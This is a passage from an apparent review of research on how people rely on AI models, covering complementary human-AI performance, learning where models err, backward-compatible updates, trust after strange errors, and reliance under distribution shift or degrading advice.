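The worked example supports most of this. When half the patients were atypical, B and the clinician together made 155 errors, compared with 235 for B alone and 200 for the clinician alone. The team met the standard, although the hospital could have cut errors to 140 by accepting A's predictions for every patient. Then B got worse on routine patients, and the team's errors rose to 225. Nobody could have predicted this from the team's earlier success, and Ferrario and colleagues note that current definitions do not specify how well complementary performance should hold up when the data change.

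They also point out that a gain for the whole group can hide a failure in a subgroup. They propose subtracting the cost of the interaction from the gain. Before the shift, B and the clinician together made 32 fewer errors than B alone, but the clinician had to decide 200 cases. At ten minutes each, that is about an hour of work for each error avoided. A hospital might accept that to prevent deaths but not to prevent minor coding mistakes.

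Ferrario and colleagues still treat a record of complementary performance as evidence that a person and a model working together form a reliable process, to be weighed with other evidence such as outside validation, staff training and monitoring. Complementary performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. For example, a person who always defers to a perfect model is reliable, even though no team can outperform that model.

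This reply answers the objections about relative accuracy and cost well, because a small or expensive gain then counts as weak evidence. It also makes past results a reason to accept the process's output when a decision has to be made. But past results support that output only to the extent that present conditions match past ones. Ferrario and colleagues accept that shifts, model updates and changes in the users can quickly weaken this support, and they call for monitoring and fresh validation when these occur. A hospital using model B would need to keep checking the model's errors on routine patients, even though its good record on those patients gives staff the least reason to check.

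## Experiments on the pattern of a model's errors

Clinicians and lenders benefit from knowing where a model errs. Whether people learn this, and what else they conclude from the errors they see, are empirical questions. Researchers have studied both mainly by paying members of the public small amounts to complete short online tasks. The simplest experiments vary only how often the model is right.

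### Stated and observed accuracy

Staff usually hear a model's accuracy on held-out data before they see it work. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments on how laypeople combine this stated accuracy with the accuracy they then observe. They recorded how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's and asked how much they trusted it. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy people observed.

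People respond to the accuracy they observe, which helps after a shift because observed accuracy reflects the new conditions, unlike stated accuracy. But they can do this only where they learn the outcomes.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also varied the model's confidence in its predictions. Confidence accounted for about 11% of the variation in what people believed about the predictions, but had no clear effect on how often they agreed with the model or switched to its answer, or on how much trust they reported. Stated accuracy affected all four measures, but never accounted for more than 3.5% of the variation. A performance figure can therefore affect people's beliefs about a model's predictions but have little effect on whether they follow them.

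He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or team performance. Even someone who understands that a model is right 80% of the time still does not know which predictions to reject.

### Learning where a model errs

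*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game built to study how people learn an error boundary. The game is set on an assembly line, where an assistant named Marvin labels each box as defective or not. The player can accept the label, which earns 4 cents if it is right and costs 16 cents if it is wrong, or choose "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

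The true labels are random, so players cannot learn to judge the boxes themselves. They can only learn which boxes Marvin gets wrong, and these follow a rule such as "wrong on every box that is blue and square". Marvin is right 80% of the time, so a player who accepts every label breaks even on average. A player who always computes also breaks even, while one who knows the rule can earn $3.20 per 100 boxes.

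Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined what makes such a boundary learnable. Players learned the boundary more easily when few conditions defined it (high *parsimony*) and the model erred consistently within it (low *stochasticity*). These results suggest that model B in the earlier hospital example would be hard to work with, because a clinician would often see it get an atypical patient right.

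Learning is easier in the game than it would be in a hospital or bank. Players see the outcome at once and can always fall back on a perfect answer, whereas a lender may wait a year or more to find out whether a loan was good, and a clinician's own judgement can be wrong. Players also risk only a few cents. Although the results are good evidence that some boundaries are harder to learn than others, they are weak evidence that a professional would learn even a simple one.

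### Updates that put errors in new places

When developers replace a model with a more accurate one, the new model may fail where the old one did not. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor uses a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy, and learns over a year that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the new errors and may act on its wrong predictions.

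They tested this in the game by updating Marvin halfway through 150 boxes, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, the new version erred only on some of the boxes that the old one had got wrong. If the old version failed on blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. These players earned more after the update. For another group, the new version erred on boxes that the old one had got right. These players did worse than players whose assistant had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn again which boxes Marvin got wrong.

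Suppose a player knows the old rule perfectly and keeps using it after an update moves all of Marvin's errors elsewhere. In every 100 boxes, the player computes 20 that Marvin now labels correctly, accepts 65 correct labels and accepts 15 wrong ones. The player's earnings fall from $3.20 to $0.20, even though Marvin now makes fewer errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a *compatibility score*:

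C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The score does not reflect where new errors fall. In the readmission example, even if both of the new model's errors per 100 patients are new, it is still right about 93 of the 95 patients the old model got right. The resulting score of 98% looks harmless, but both errors may concern patients for whom the doctor has stopped checking the predictions. Bansal and colleagues also define *local* compatibility, which requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. This is closer to what matters, but a developer would have to know which predictions each user trusts.

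One experiment tested how compatible ordinary retraining is by comparing a classifier trained on 200 cases with another trained on 5,000, using records of hospital deaths, credit risk and reoffending. With logistic regression, the AUC for hospital deaths rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the compatibility score was only 0.40, meaning that the new model got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. For credit risk, the AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.77, with a compatibility score of 0.66. These figures probably overstate the usual disruption, because few deployed models go from 200 training cases to 5,000 in one update.

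Developers can reduce the disruption by changing the training objective. Training usually minimises a loss L, which penalises wrong predictions. Bansal and colleagues minimise L + λD, where D is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old model got right, so each of those cases counts 1 + λ times. On all three kinds of records, compatibility rose at first with little loss of performance, but raising it further reduced performance more. They did not test whether people work better with the retrained models.

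### Failures on tasks that people find easy

Marvin's errors followed arbitrary rules, so players had little reason to expect one kind of error more than another. People do have such expectations about real models, and *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that these expectations come from how we judge other people.

In their mathematical model, an observer assumes that a solver has a single level of ability within a field, and that tasks in the field can be ranked by difficulty. Solvers with more ability are more likely to succeed, and harder tasks are more likely to be failed. Failing an easy task is therefore stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one, and solving a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one. Standard methods for scoring school tests rest on the same assumptions.

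Suppose an observer at first thinks a solver is equally likely to be strong or weak. With these hypothetical rates, Bayes' rule gives the following conclusions after one result.

| Result | Chance for a strong solver | Chance for a weak solver | Probability that the solver is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails an easy task** | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| **Fails a hard task** | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| **Solves an easy task** | 95% | 75% | 56% |
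| **Solves a hard task** | 60% | 20% | 75% |

This reasoning works if the observer knows which tasks are hard for the solver. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people judge difficulty for a machine partly by difficulty for humans:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

They call this *human projection*, and λ, between 0 and 1, is its strength. It misleads people whenever a machine finds different things difficult.

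The researchers tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of online participants who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. This result is now out of date, but it gave the researchers a model whose errors did not follow the human pattern.

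The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group heard about the other, and the instructions didn't mention difficulty. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest. Participants overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

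Estimates for people fell about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, however, the slope for people was almost the same as for ChatGPT. The overall difference may therefore partly reflect a belief that machines are good at mathematics, and may not mean that participants projected only half of human difficulty onto the machine.

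Each participant then saw whether the solver had got another problem right and revised an earlier estimate. The fitted slopes imply that a failure by ChatGPT on an easy problem lowered estimates about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a hard problem raised them about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Both effects fit the theory, but the effect of a single failure on an easy problem was modest.

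Participants did not know that human difficulty was a poor guide to ChatGPT's errors, so relying on it was also reasonable without other information. It would be more worrying if people still relied on it after gaining experience, and a further experiment tested whether they did.

### All or nothing

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI system cannot settle on using it for some types of task and not others, which complementary performance requires. If a firm that projects in this way sees the system outperform people on hard tasks, it concludes that the system is more able than people and so must be better at easy tasks too. If the system does worse than people on the tasks assigned to it, the firm concludes that the system is worse at everything. In the long run, the firm uses the system for everything or for nothing.

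In the experiment, participants assigned 60 problems one by one to a person or an AI system, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the system solved 66% of both. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to assign the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the system, which would get 14.4 of the 20 solved on average. The system alone would solve 13.2, and people alone 10.1.

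Some participants saw the system presented as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, while others saw it presented as a "black box". With Morgan, 34% used the system for everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% with the black box. A human-like presentation seems to encourage people to judge a machine as they would a person.

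The result for good decisions is less secure than the result for overuse, as it comes from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, participants were also less likely to use the black box for everything, but they were no more likely to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people, and labelled the problems more clearly in the second sample. In both samples, many people needed more than 60 trials, or better information, to learn a boundary with only two regions.

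Participants could earn bonuses of a few dollars at most. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which even very large incentives had little effect on errors in updating beliefs, so the low stakes are a less serious objection than the participants' lack of professional experience with the task.

### Useless answers to parents' questions

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked. When it fails, it gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, Dewey might give advice on whether to install the seat in the front or the back, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are equally useless to the parent, but a person could have misunderstood the question as one about installation, while the baby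 food answer is a much stranger mistake.

The researchers selected five pairs of exchanges from real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and received useless answers. Parents rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless. They also estimated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way, and these estimates differed widely within each pair.

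The main experiment had 905 participants, all parents of children under 18 or people expecting or hoping to have a child. Each read three useful answers followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were more reasonable errors for 451 participants and less reasonable errors for the other 454. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75% more among those who saw the less reasonable errors, and their estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more.

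The type of error also affected participants' behaviour. At the end, they could take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who saw reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. The difference in link choices is well supported, but the difference in use is based on only about 15 people in the first group and 6 in the second.

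Both groups judged the same chatbot, which usually gave useful answers, so its true accuracy cannot explain why their estimates differed. The errors were also equally useless to the person asking, so the experiment shows that an error's apparent strangeness can affect trust independently of how unhelpful the error is. In medicine, people may lose trust faster in a model that makes errors no doctor would make than in a worse model that makes familiar ones. The experiment does not show how long such a loss lasts, because participants saw only five answers.

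### Capable models and costly mistakes

People's guesses about where a model will succeed affect which cases they give it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that a more capable model can therefore perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it makes no errors. If users assume the second can do all mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

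Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, the estimate did not change. The researchers trained a program on the responses to predict people's beliefs, then compared those beliefs with the performance of eight language models.

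Vafa and colleagues score models by weighting mistakes according to how certain a user must be before using the model. For a user who needs at least 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, at 0.569. For a user who needs 99%, it had the worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. They conclude that people become overconfident in larger models after brief use, and so may deploy them where the models fail.

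The evidence for this reversal is thin. At the 99% setting, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. That average was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. The score also adjusts for the number of errors, so making fewer of them does little to improve GPT-4's score. People seem to foresee a strong model's errors no better than a weak model's, but a strong model could still do less harm overall. The models tested are now old, so their ranking has only historical interest.

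### Errors that look wrong and errors that look normal

A model's error does no harm if the user notices it in time. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested whether people reject wrong recommendations more often when they see signs of a problem. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to decide which of two photographs showed more people. Real image-recognition models supplied the recommendations, and the researchers deliberately made half of them wrong.

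Some errors looked normal because the photograph was clear and the model gave the wrong answer a high probability. Others looked abnormal because the photograph was dark or blurred, or because the model gave low and nearly equal probabilities to both answers.

| Share of recommendations that people rejected | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 9% | 10% |
| **Wrong, but normal in appearance** | 15% | 30% |
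| **Wrong and visibly abnormal** | 28% | 41% |

Visible signs of trouble helped, but people still accepted most of the abnormal errors. They correctly identified 59% of the animals and 72% of the larger crowds without recommendations. Wrong recommendations lowered those figures by about 36 percentage points.

Participants could see the model's probabilities only in short explanatory videos, which were optional in some conditions. Watching the videos did not improve accuracy on the wrong recommendations. On abnormal animal errors, people with better mathematical knowledge tended to reject more recommendations after watching, while others tended to reject fewer, though most of these differences could have been chance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, suggest that people are worse at correcting a transparent model's large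 mistakes because they have too much information to take in.

Suresh and colleagues did not tell participants whether their answers were right, so people could not discover that half the recommendations were wrong. This lack of feedback makes the study more like the first weeks with a new clinical tool than the assembly-line game is. Participants also earned nothing extra for accuracy. The abnormal photographs were sometimes harder to judge, so the extra rejections may underestimate how much people noticed.

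### Errors that spread to other tasks

A bank might use one system to forecast both interest rates and defaults, and staff may judge its default forecasts by how well it forecasts interest rates. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) studied this with 611 people in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants predicted how much water two fictional crops would need. They received a helpful rule for one crop but had to work out the other themselves. For each prediction, they could use their own answer or delegate to an AI system.

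The researchers varied whether the system made large systematic errors on one of the crops. On the other crop, its predictions were always the best possible, so nobody could beat them in the long run. If people judged the two tasks separately, errors on one crop would not affect whether they delegated predictions for the other.

| Share of predictions delegated to the best-possible system | Good on both crops | Poor on the other crop |
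|---|---|---|
| **Easy crop, small constant noise** | 46% | 35% |
| **Easy crop, rare large noise** | 52% | 41% |
| **Hard crop, small constant noise** | 78% | 73% |
| **Hard crop, rare large noise** | 71% | 82% |

"Noise" here means random variation in the crop's needs that neither the person nor the system could predict. People delegated less on the easy crop when the system was poor at the hard one. Errors on the easy crop made no clear difference to delegation on the hard crop when the noise was constant, but increased it when the noise was rare and large. Erlei and colleagues had not expected that increase. Participants in that condition trusted the system less overall but had more confidence in its predictions for the hard crop.

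Whether the noise was constant or rare did not by itself clearly affect delegation to the best-possible system. For the easy crop, there was moderate evidence that people reacted more strongly to moderate but constant systematic errors than to large occasional ones.

Participants had seen 30 of the system's predictions for each crop, so they had little need to judge its accuracy on one crop by its accuracy on the other. But both tasks concerned irrigation, and some people may have formed an overall view of how well the system predicts water needs. A doctor might not generalise in this way from a model's reading of X-rays to its dosage advice.

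Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used tasks that had less in common. They told 240 participants that one assistant would help with checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, but they scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. After each answer, participants learned whether it was right and estimated the chance that the next one would be.

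People carried their beliefs from task to task. If a participant ended one task with an estimate 10 percentage points higher, their first estimate for the next task was about 3 points higher. This difference was about 4 points in an analysis that adjusted less for lasting differences between people, so part of the apparent carry-over may reflect general optimism. Participants who were more inclined to trust automation also started with higher estimates.

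Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. A well-made assistant is likely to be better than a poor one at many tasks, so its performance on one gives some evidence about the next. That evidence may mislead, as it did here, where accuracy on one task did not help predict accuracy on another. Participants also delegated more when they thought the assistant was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves.

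### When errors happen

Within each task, Biswas and colleagues compared people's revisions with those of an ideal observer. If m is the observer's current estimate and t is the number of answers seen, including the latest, a new answer should change the estimate by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n₀ is how firmly the observer held the initial belief, expressed as a number of earlier answers. People revised in the right direction but by only about half as much as the formula prescribes.

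Suppose an observer initially estimates a model's accuracy at 75%, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on four earlier answers. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate should fall to 60%, but someone who revises at half the ideal rate would lower it only to 67.5%. This slow learning is compatible with the strong reactions to Dewey's strangest errors, since people may learn too little from an ordinary mistake and still learn much more from a bizarre one.

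Erlei and colleagues cite several studies in which people reacted more strongly to errors that came early. Under the formula, an ideal observer does this too. If nine right answers come first, the estimate rises to 92%, and a wrong tenth answer lowers it to 86%. If the wrong answer comes first and nine right ones follow, the final estimate is also 86%. A sharp reaction to an early error is therefore not in itself a bias, but it becomes one if trust is still lower after all ten results than it would have been had the error come last.

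Old and recent errors are equally informative only if the model's accuracy is constant. If it may have changed, recent errors deserve more weight. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which people gave the latest outcome the most weight, the opposite of a lasting first impression. There is little evidence on when each tendency prevails. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared patterns of AI errors, including when they occur.

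### Agreement on decisions and on reasons

When people cannot check an answer, they may judge an adviser by its reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) varied advisers' recommendations and reasons separately in a study of 121 people in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. One recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite decision. The third recommended the favoured decision and gave reasons based on the participant's own values.

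When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of the choices, about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that shared only their decision and 8 more than the one that shared both. Participants shifted towards the adviser that shared both when asked about using the same advisers for new tasks, though no adviser was a consistent favourite. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% when they would consult it to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

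Some participants may have wanted an argument they had not considered, which is a good reason to consult an adviser but a poor reason to let it act. The dilemmas also had no right answers, so the preference for shared reasons does not show how people would respond to a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation. A doctor who sees that a pneumonia model lowers its risk estimate because of asthma has a reason to doubt its estimates for other patients, even if its estimate for this patient is right.

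## Experiments in which the inputs or the model's quality change

Some researchers have tested how people respond when they are given cases unlike the model's training data, or when the model's advice gets worse while they are using it. Most participants were again members of the public rather than professionals.

### Young defendants and short biographies

People working with a model usually do better than people alone but worse than the model alone. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, suggested that one reason is that experiments usually split data randomly into training and test sets, so people see only in-distribution cases. They expected people to contribute more on out-of-distribution cases, where people might notice the model applying a pattern that no longer held.

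The study used three datasets. The first, known as ICPSR, covers 40,551 American defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009. The task was to predict whether each would break the terms of pretrial release by missing a court date or being arrested again. The second, COMPAS, covers 7,214 defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The third contains 205,360 short online biographies, and the task was to choose each person's profession from five: teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist.

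To create a shift, the researchers trained simple linear models only on defendants aged 25 or over (26 or over in COMPAS) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as the out-of-distribution cases. For the defendants, this has the form of covariate shift because age is an input. The researchers chose the cut-offs to make accuracy drop as much as possible, so the results are not estimates of the drop a court should expect.

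| Accuracy | People alone, in-distribution | Model alone, in-distribution | People alone, out-of-distribution | Model alone, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ICPSR** | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| **COMPAS** | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| **Biographies** | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate on the defendants, so the ICPSR model was barely useful for young defendants. People also found them harder to predict than older defendants, but did better on short biographies than on long ones.

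Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided equally among six conditions. After a training phase of two to six examples with the true answers, each participant judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. The conditions differed in the help participants received during training and the main task. Some participants never saw the model's predictions, some saw them only in training, and others saw them throughout.

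Every group was significantly less accurate than the model on in-distribution cases. The gap narrowed on out-of-distribution cases, but no group was significantly more accurate than the model. On these cases, a few groups did slightly better than the model when judging defendants, while all six groups were still significantly worse when judging biographies.

The narrower gap is not good evidence that people improved. In ICPSR, people working alone went from 7.5 percentage points behind the model to 0.9 ahead because, although their accuracy fell by 5 points, the model's fell by more. Help from the model made no significant difference to people's accuracy in either recidivism dataset, though seeing its predictions did help them with biographies.

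### Agreement is not always reliance

In ICPSR, people's answers matched the model's about 10 percentage points less often for younger defendants than for older ones. The pattern in COMPAS was similar, though the drop was not significant in two of the six conditions. With biographies, agreement was slightly higher on out-of-distribution examples, usually by less than 2 points, and significantly so in only one condition.

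When agreement with the model dropped in the recidivism tasks, Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that people recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong about young defendants. But agreement also dropped among people who never saw the model's predictions, so the drop in their case must have had another cause.

Lower accuracy explains part of the drop. Suppose a person is right with probability s and the model with probability q, and their errors are unrelated. Their answers to a yes-or-no question then match at the rate

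A = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q)

The ICPSR accuracies give 54% for older defendants and 51% for younger ones. Liu and colleagues observed a larger drop, which suggests that people and the model shared more mistakes about the older defendants. This may be because a linear model trained on older people extends its age trend below 25 and rates nearly all young defendants as high risk, which people would not do.

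In ICPSR, people agreed with wrong predictions less often for younger defendants in all six conditions, but in five of the six they also agreed with correct predictions less often, so they were not simply better at picking out the model's mistakes. People who saw the model's predictions during the main task also repeated its mistakes about young defendants more often than people who had received no help.

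### Explanations that people could explore

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people use a model better when they can experiment with it. Some participants saw a static explanation, with colours marking the features that pushed the prediction one way or the other. Others had an interactive version that let them change a defendant's age, race or criminal record, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

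The interactive version did not make people significantly more accurate or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In ICPSR, the group that had it throughout agreed with wrong predictions more often than any other group. People in both recidivism tasks still found the model's help more useful when it was interactive.

The researchers then asked participants which three features had most influenced their decisions. In ICPSR, people who had used the interactive version were more likely to name age and type of offence, and less likely to name previous convictions. In COMPAS, they were more likely to name race and sex, and less likely to name the seriousness of the charge. Liu and colleagues worry that exploring a model interactively reinforces existing biases. In ICPSR, it also drew attention away from the most informative features, which were previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear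 in court. In COMPAS, race was among the three features most strongly correlated with reoffending, so attention to it was not necessarily a statistical error. The researchers included race to see how people would use it, and say that a deployed model should leave it out.

Paying attention to age might have helped participants here, because age separated the training data from the new cases. But they would have needed to know that the model had no data on anyone under 25. Moving a slider from 40 to 20 shows how the prediction changes, but not that the model is extrapolating. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tools could tell users how closely a case resembles the training data.

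In a pilot study, 15 university students tended to reject predictions when the explanation went against their intuition. Some objected that a violent offence should not lower the predicted risk. The researchers thought the pattern could be real, because defendants who face severe penalties may behave more carefully before trial. A doctor would have been right to reject the pneumonia model's asthma rule, but someone who rejects every surprising pattern will also reject some that are real.

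### More reliance on unfamiliar cases

*You'd Better Stop!*, a study of reliance under covariate shift by Chiang and Yin (2021), had the opposite result. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, describe its finding as surprising: people relied on the model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, say people did this because they thought their own performance was worse on those cases.

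The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because agreement can fall while reliance rises. Suppose a person and a model would independently give the same answer in 65 of 100 familiar cases and 55 of 100 unfamiliar ones. After seeing the model's answers, the person switches to them in 7 of the 35 familiar disagreements (20%) and 15 of the 45 unfamiliar ones (33%). Agreement is then 72% for familiar cases and 70% for unfamiliar ones, even though the person relied on the model more in the unfamiliar cases.

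In the COMPAS results, when people could not see the model's predictions during the main task, they agreed with the model significantly less for young defendants in all three conditions. When they could see the predictions, the drop was significant in only one of the three. Seeing the predictions may have shifted people's answers towards the model's more strongly for young defendants, but these comparisons do not test that directly.

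Self-confidence could explain much of what remains. A 22-year-old defendant's profile has the same seven entries as a 40-year-old's, so people may not notice that it is harder to judge, whereas a short biography visibly lacks information. Based on interviews in the pilot study, Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt less sure about short biographies and turned to the model, which would fit the slightly higher agreement. If so, they were wrong to feel less sure, since people working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones. Turning to the model was still sensible, because it was 8 points more accurate than they were.

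Participants also differed in what they knew. Liu and colleagues note that Chiang and Yin studied people who knew about the shift, whereas the instructions in their own experiment did not mention one. Knowing about a shift could either reduce or increase reliance on the model, because someone who learns that the cases are unusual has a reason to doubt both the model and themselves. They will rely on the model more if they doubt themselves more than they doubt the model.

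Lack of feedback could change how people weigh their own judgment against the model's. Without outcomes, people can feel their own uncertainty about a case but not the model's. If a shift makes cases feel harder, they may assume that the cases are no harder for the model than before. Relying on the model more is justified only if their own error rate has risen further than the model's. Outcomes would show them both error rates, but Liu and colleagues' participants saw true answers for at most six training cases, too few to learn either rate.

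Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty without a shift. They gave 200 people biographies from the same five professions, including some that the model had misclassified. Participants received no feedback and were not told the model's accuracy. About half also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the prediction. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong predictions on easy biographies, but this benefit disappeared as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones the highlights may have had the opposite effect. A shift that makes cases harder for people may therefore also remove the benefit of such explanations.

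### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Many users must judge a model before they know any outcomes. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, hypothesized that these users judge the model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure.

The experiments used real data from speed dating. Participants read 22 facts about a person and their date, predicted whether the person would want to meet the date again, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. In the first experiment, the first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly given the same answer. The model agreed with this majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of those cases, depending on the group. All groups then judged the same 10 further cases. Participants received no feedback, but those who had seen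 the model agree with the majority answer more often relied on it more in the last 10 cases.

In a second experiment, the researchers told participants between the two phases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 cases. Participants' reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a clear effect. A third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Disagreeing confidently made people rely on the model less if they had agreed with it mainly on cases they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had agreed mainly on cases they were unsure of.

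How often a person agrees with a model can be a reasonable guide to the model's accuracy if the person is usually right. By the formula above, if a person is right on 90% of the cases they feel sure about and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, agreement on those cases falls from 82% to 66%, which an attentive user might notice. But if the shift has also reduced the person's accuracy to 60%, the same decline in the model lowers agreement only from 58% to 54%. A person who is right half the time on yes-or-no questions will agree with any model about half the time, whatever its accuracy, as long as the person's errors and the model's are unrelated.

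The problem is worse when the person and the model make the same errors. If a hospital switches to a laboratory test with a different normal range, and both the doctor and the model keep using the old range, they will agree on the wrong diagnosis, and the doctor will take that agreement as evidence that the model is reliable. Lu and Yin warn that people who are unaware of their own biases may rely too much on models that share those biases and too little on models that could correct them.

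Agreement with the model may also be a misleading cue because people tend to feel sure about familiar cases, which often resemble the training data. A model's predictions can keep matching a clinician's judgment on these cases while the model fails on a new group of patients about whom the clinician has no firm opinion.

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) note in *To Err Is AI!* that feedback from one dataset is unreliable for out-of-distribution cases, so an overall accuracy figure can make matters worse. Lu and Yin gave people an accuracy figure for cases they had just seen, but a hospital may have only the developer's test result. If staff treat that result the same way, they could disregard a growing number of disagreements with the model, which might be their only early sign of a shift.

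Lai and colleagues studied a task in which people's own judgement is a better check on the model. They asked 240 crowdworkers to act as moderators of online comments and write keyword rules for when to trust a model that detects abusive language. Participants could search the comments for a word and, in some versions, see how the model had classified the results. One model was trained on comments from the same community and another on different data.

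With both models, the rules raised precision (the share of flagged comments that were abusive) above that of the model alone. The combination also beat simple keyword filtering when the model was in-distribution, but not when it was out-of-distribution. Crowdworkers could find regions where even the out-of-distribution model was more reliable, but that was not enough to make it worth using. A layperson can usually recognise an abusive comment by reading it, but a loan officer can't check a default forecast that way.

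### Advice that gets worse

A shift can also be a decline over time. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, studied this at Paderborn University with 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Some participants sorted geometric figures according to rules they did not know, and others judged whether pictures of faces and everyday objects were real or fake. They did the task first without help, then again with advice they believed came from an AI system.

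The researchers had scripted the advice to include frequent errors in the middle phase of the session. People reported more trust and less distrust after the advice got worse, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

The reason is unclear. People who did not know the sorting rules, or could not tell a fake photograph from a real one, had little basis for recognising bad advice. The ratings may also partly reflect growing familiarity with the task, or the end of the phase with frequent errors. Peters and Scharlau measured trust and distrust with one question each, but that alone would not explain why both answers moved opposite to the predicted direction.

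Some participants were also told to remain sceptical and review each piece of advice critically, while others received neutral information. The sceptical instruction lowered performance and did not affect how trust and distrust changed.

General scepticism could do harm, because an instruction to be careful does not help people tell wrong advice from right. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time alone and can't tell good advice from bad. When the advice is right 80% of the time, each extra rejection lowers the expected number of correct answers by 0.15. If the advice's accuracy falls to 50%, each extra rejection raises that number by 0.15. An equal increase in rejections throughout would therefore help overall only if the period of low accuracy lasted longer than the period of high accuracy.

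### Beliefs that do not move

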